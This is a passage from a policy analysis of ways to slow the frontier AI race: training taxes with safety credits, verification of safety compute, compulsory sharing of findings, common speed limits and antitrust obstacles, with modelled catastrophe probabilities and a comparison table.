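This kind of credit would cost more than the tax raises. Measured in capability, the tax takes 0.1 from the leader, but the credits give back 0.125 to the leader and 0.025 to the laggard. The leader gets back more than it pays because the credit also makes the laggard more competitive.

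A credit that could only reduce a tax bill would cost the government less, because a laggard below the exemption owes no tax and so would get no credit. But to restore the old level of safety, the credit would have to cancel the leader's whole tax, and the government would collect nothing from a careful leader. In the example schedule, the tax on a 30-unit run is 30, so a leader that could barely afford the run before the tax would need a credit of 30 to afford it again.

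The policy could still be useful. A leader that would otherwise use its lead to get further ahead would have to choose between doing safety work and paying the tax. But a government couldn't use the same money both to make up for the lost lead and to pay for public services.

### Verifying safety work

Developers would have a strong incentive to describe ordinary research as safety work. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* predicts that regulators will find it very difficult to tell the two apart, because companies know more about their own research than regulators do and most of it will probably serve both purposes.

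The AI Futures Project would require companies to publish the results and most of the code from the computing they count as safety work. A company that used this computing for capability research would then pay for work that also benefited its rivals. However, companies might keep their best code and algorithms out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the experiments less relevant to their most advanced models. The AI Futures Project therefore suggests starting with a requirement of about 5% of compute, a small enough share that it would be tolerable if companies spent it all on capabilities. The requirement could rise to 25% if the system worked well. A tax credit could start small in the same way.

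Even genuine safety work can encourage developers to go faster. Gan calculates what happens if all three labs must spend a larger share of their compute on safety:

| Compute spent on safety | Compute spent on capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% |
| 10% | 59% | 68% |
| 25% | 75% | 54% |

The extra safety work lowers the risk, but the labs offset part of that reduction by racing faster. A tax credit that led developers to do more safety work could have a similar effect.

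Tax authorities would object to credits that wiped out the revenue, and small developers might object that only companies with large tax bills could use them. A government could instead audit companies and fine those that neglect safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) finds that audits and fines increase safety investment without public funds, but reduce the profits from adopting language models and so might slow adoption. A government could also keep the tax revenue and pay for safety research itself. Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) notes that the economist Charles Jones has raised the possibility of funding safety research with a tax on GPUs, the chips used for AI. The government then wouldn't have to decide which company's work deserved a credit, but the leader would still lose time to the tax.

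### Sharing capability findings

In an ordinary close race, a developer can get ahead by making one more discovery. If all developers had to publish their discoveries immediately, they would stay level. Gan calls this open source in its ideal form, and finds that developers would then choose the same pace as under a common rule that maximised their joint profits.

Sharing removes two reasons to race. One lab's research moves every lab's arrival date by the same amount, so it doesn't improve that lab's chance of winning the prize. The lab also weighs the benefit of finishing sooner against the danger from the whole industry, not just from its own third, because its research speeds up every lab. It would therefore accept a month's delay in return for a 0.25% cut in cumulative hazard, as it would under a common rule, instead of requiring a cut of 8.3%.

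The labs are level in every row of the table, but the risks are very different:

| Three level labs | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings are private | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Findings are private, but speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Every lab shares all its findings immediately | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

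So a small lead is dangerous in this model only if developers can gain by trying to extend it. A training tax that brings developers level doesn't have the same effect as sharing, because each of them can still try to pull ahead again.

In practice, labs would publish more slowly and less completely. Under Gan's estimate of the value of arriving earlier, if one of three equal labs could publish its findings three months late and use the head start, its chance of winning would rise from 33% to 38%. Gains of similar size drive the race in the model. Labs could also keep their best research private, and even if they all knew the same methods, they would still differ in the size of their training runs and the quality of their internal models.

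Foreign rivals could also read the findings, which Gan's model leaves out. The AI Futures Project argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because the American models they distil and the algorithms they steal would be worse. Publishing the algorithms would give up much of that benefit. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) raises a related objection to open release. In its model, releasing a system publicly leads to a Red Queen's race, in which everyone must keep advancing just to hold their relative position, while a temporary gap in capability improves welfare. A panel of language models estimated the paper's capability figures from benchmark results, so it is weak evidence about how large the gap should be.

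American companies used to publish much more. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* notes that OpenAI published the design and training recipe of GPT-3 in 2020, and that in 2022 Google published detailed scaling laws, which describe how a model's capabilities depend on its compute, data and design. The field didn't slow down, but this is weak evidence about Gan's result, because companies could still keep other findings secret and few thought their models could cause a catastrophe.

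The leading company would lose the most from compulsory sharing because it would have to give away its main advantage. National security officials would object that the policy helped foreign rivals. People who want to limit concentrated power might prefer this policy to all the others, but it raises no money and could give more people access to dangerous knowledge.

### A common limit on speed

A government could instead limit every developer's research directly. In Gan's model, the labs do best as a group if each spends only 0.06% of its compute on capability research. The probability of catastrophe then falls to 6%, the same as with complete sharing, but the labs can keep their findings private.

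That is close to a complete stop, and the takeoff period lasts almost six years. If the rule can delay arrival by at most 12 months, the best limit is 7.7% of compute and the probability of catastrophe is 47%. The benefit is also smaller if AI is less dangerous. When racing leads to catastrophe 25% of the time, the unrestricted common rule lowers the risk to 4%.

One careful lab can achieve much less than the common rule. If it alone cuts research to 0.06%, its two rivals slow down only from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 57%. That drop is about a quarter of the one the common rule brings. A voluntary agreement wouldn't hold, because each lab could raise its chance of winning by speeding up again.

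Gan applies the same reasoning to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026. The companies agreed to internal controls, outside audits and board oversight, but the accord doesn't limit speed or impose penalties. In the model, the accord can reduce risk by improving safety work, but it doesn't slow the race.

A limit on all developers needn't shrink the lead. If a laggard is three months behind and both developers slow to half speed, the laggard will need six months to reach the leader's present position, unless it can catch up by copying. That gives the leader more time for safety work, but only if the limit slows both developers in proportion. A cap on the absolute size of training runs would restrict the leader more and could make the race closer.

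The AI Futures Project suggests several practical versions. Companies could be required to spend at least 70% of their compute on serving customers and 25% on published safety research, leaving at most 5% for capability research. Or they could be barred from using a model to help with AI research until nine months after it finished training. Its preferred long-run approach is to have outside assessors estimate the danger at each company and to set a maximum, for example a 1% existential risk per month. This approach would slow companies most when the danger was greatest, but it would depend more on the assessors' judgement and the government's honesty than limits on compute, which are easier to apply equally.

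### Competition law

Companies that agreed on a limit among themselves might break the law. US competition law treats agreements between rivals to restrict output as illegal, whatever the reason for them. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, argues that a court could treat a joint pause this way. Commitments, inspections and penalties would make a pause more effective, but they would also help prove that an agreement existed. Safety might not be an accepted defence, since the Supreme Court rejected engineers' claim in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* that competing on price would endanger the public.

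In September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, arguing that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down and so made subscriptions less valuable. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the alleged agreement consisted largely of an essay by Dario Amodei and public replies from the other companies' leaders on the same day. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for some safety discussions, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the companies didn't need to wait for one. Felstead's *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) points out that the risk of being sued may discourage cooperation even if such a suit fails.

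Some senators tried to add an antitrust exemption for AI companies to a defence bill, according to Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an exemption a ruse. The Trump administration has called it "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, doubted that companies seeking both regulation and an exemption were sincere (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Most of the competition experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted the authorities to explain which kinds of cooperation were legal.

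A limit set by law would largely avoid the problem of collusion, since companies that obey a statute aren't conspiring. So would a tax, which doesn't require rivals to agree on anything. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* says that democratic governments, not companies, should decide the pace of AI. But President Trump has rejected calls for regulation. Investors who have spent so much on data centres would object to slower progress, and companies that are behind would object to a rule that made it harder to overtake the leader.

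### How the designs compare

The table compares the four designs with a plain training tax, assuming that the leader has the largest training run.

| Design | Lead | Gain from speed | Concentrated power | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive training tax | Shorter | Often higher for the leader | Somewhat lower | Moderate, unless developers shrink their runs |
| Progressive profit tax | Usually unchanged | Lower | Less wealth for the winner, but the same control over AI | Potentially large, but late and hard to collect |
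| Training tax with safety credits | Unchanged if credits refund the leader's tax | Still high | About the same | Little from careful developers |
| Shared findings | None | Very low if sharing is immediate and complete | Much lower | None |
| Common speed limit | Unchanged or longer in months | Low for those who comply, high for those who cheat | About the same | None |

If the main goal is for the winners to share their gains, a progressive profit tax is the best substitute. It would also work well with a common speed limit, because it makes cheating less rewarding. In Gan's model, the two-thirds tax on the prize lowers the safety benefit a lab demands for a month's delay from 8.3% to 4.5%. That is still far above the 0.25% at which labs would keep to the limit voluntarily, so the government would have to enforce the limit.

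The choice is harder for someone mainly concerned that one developer could become dominant. A profit tax doesn't stop that developer from getting far ahead, and a speed limit may only postpone it. Preventing a long lead means keeping rivals close, and complete sharing is the only policy in the table that does so without leaving each developer a strong reason to race.
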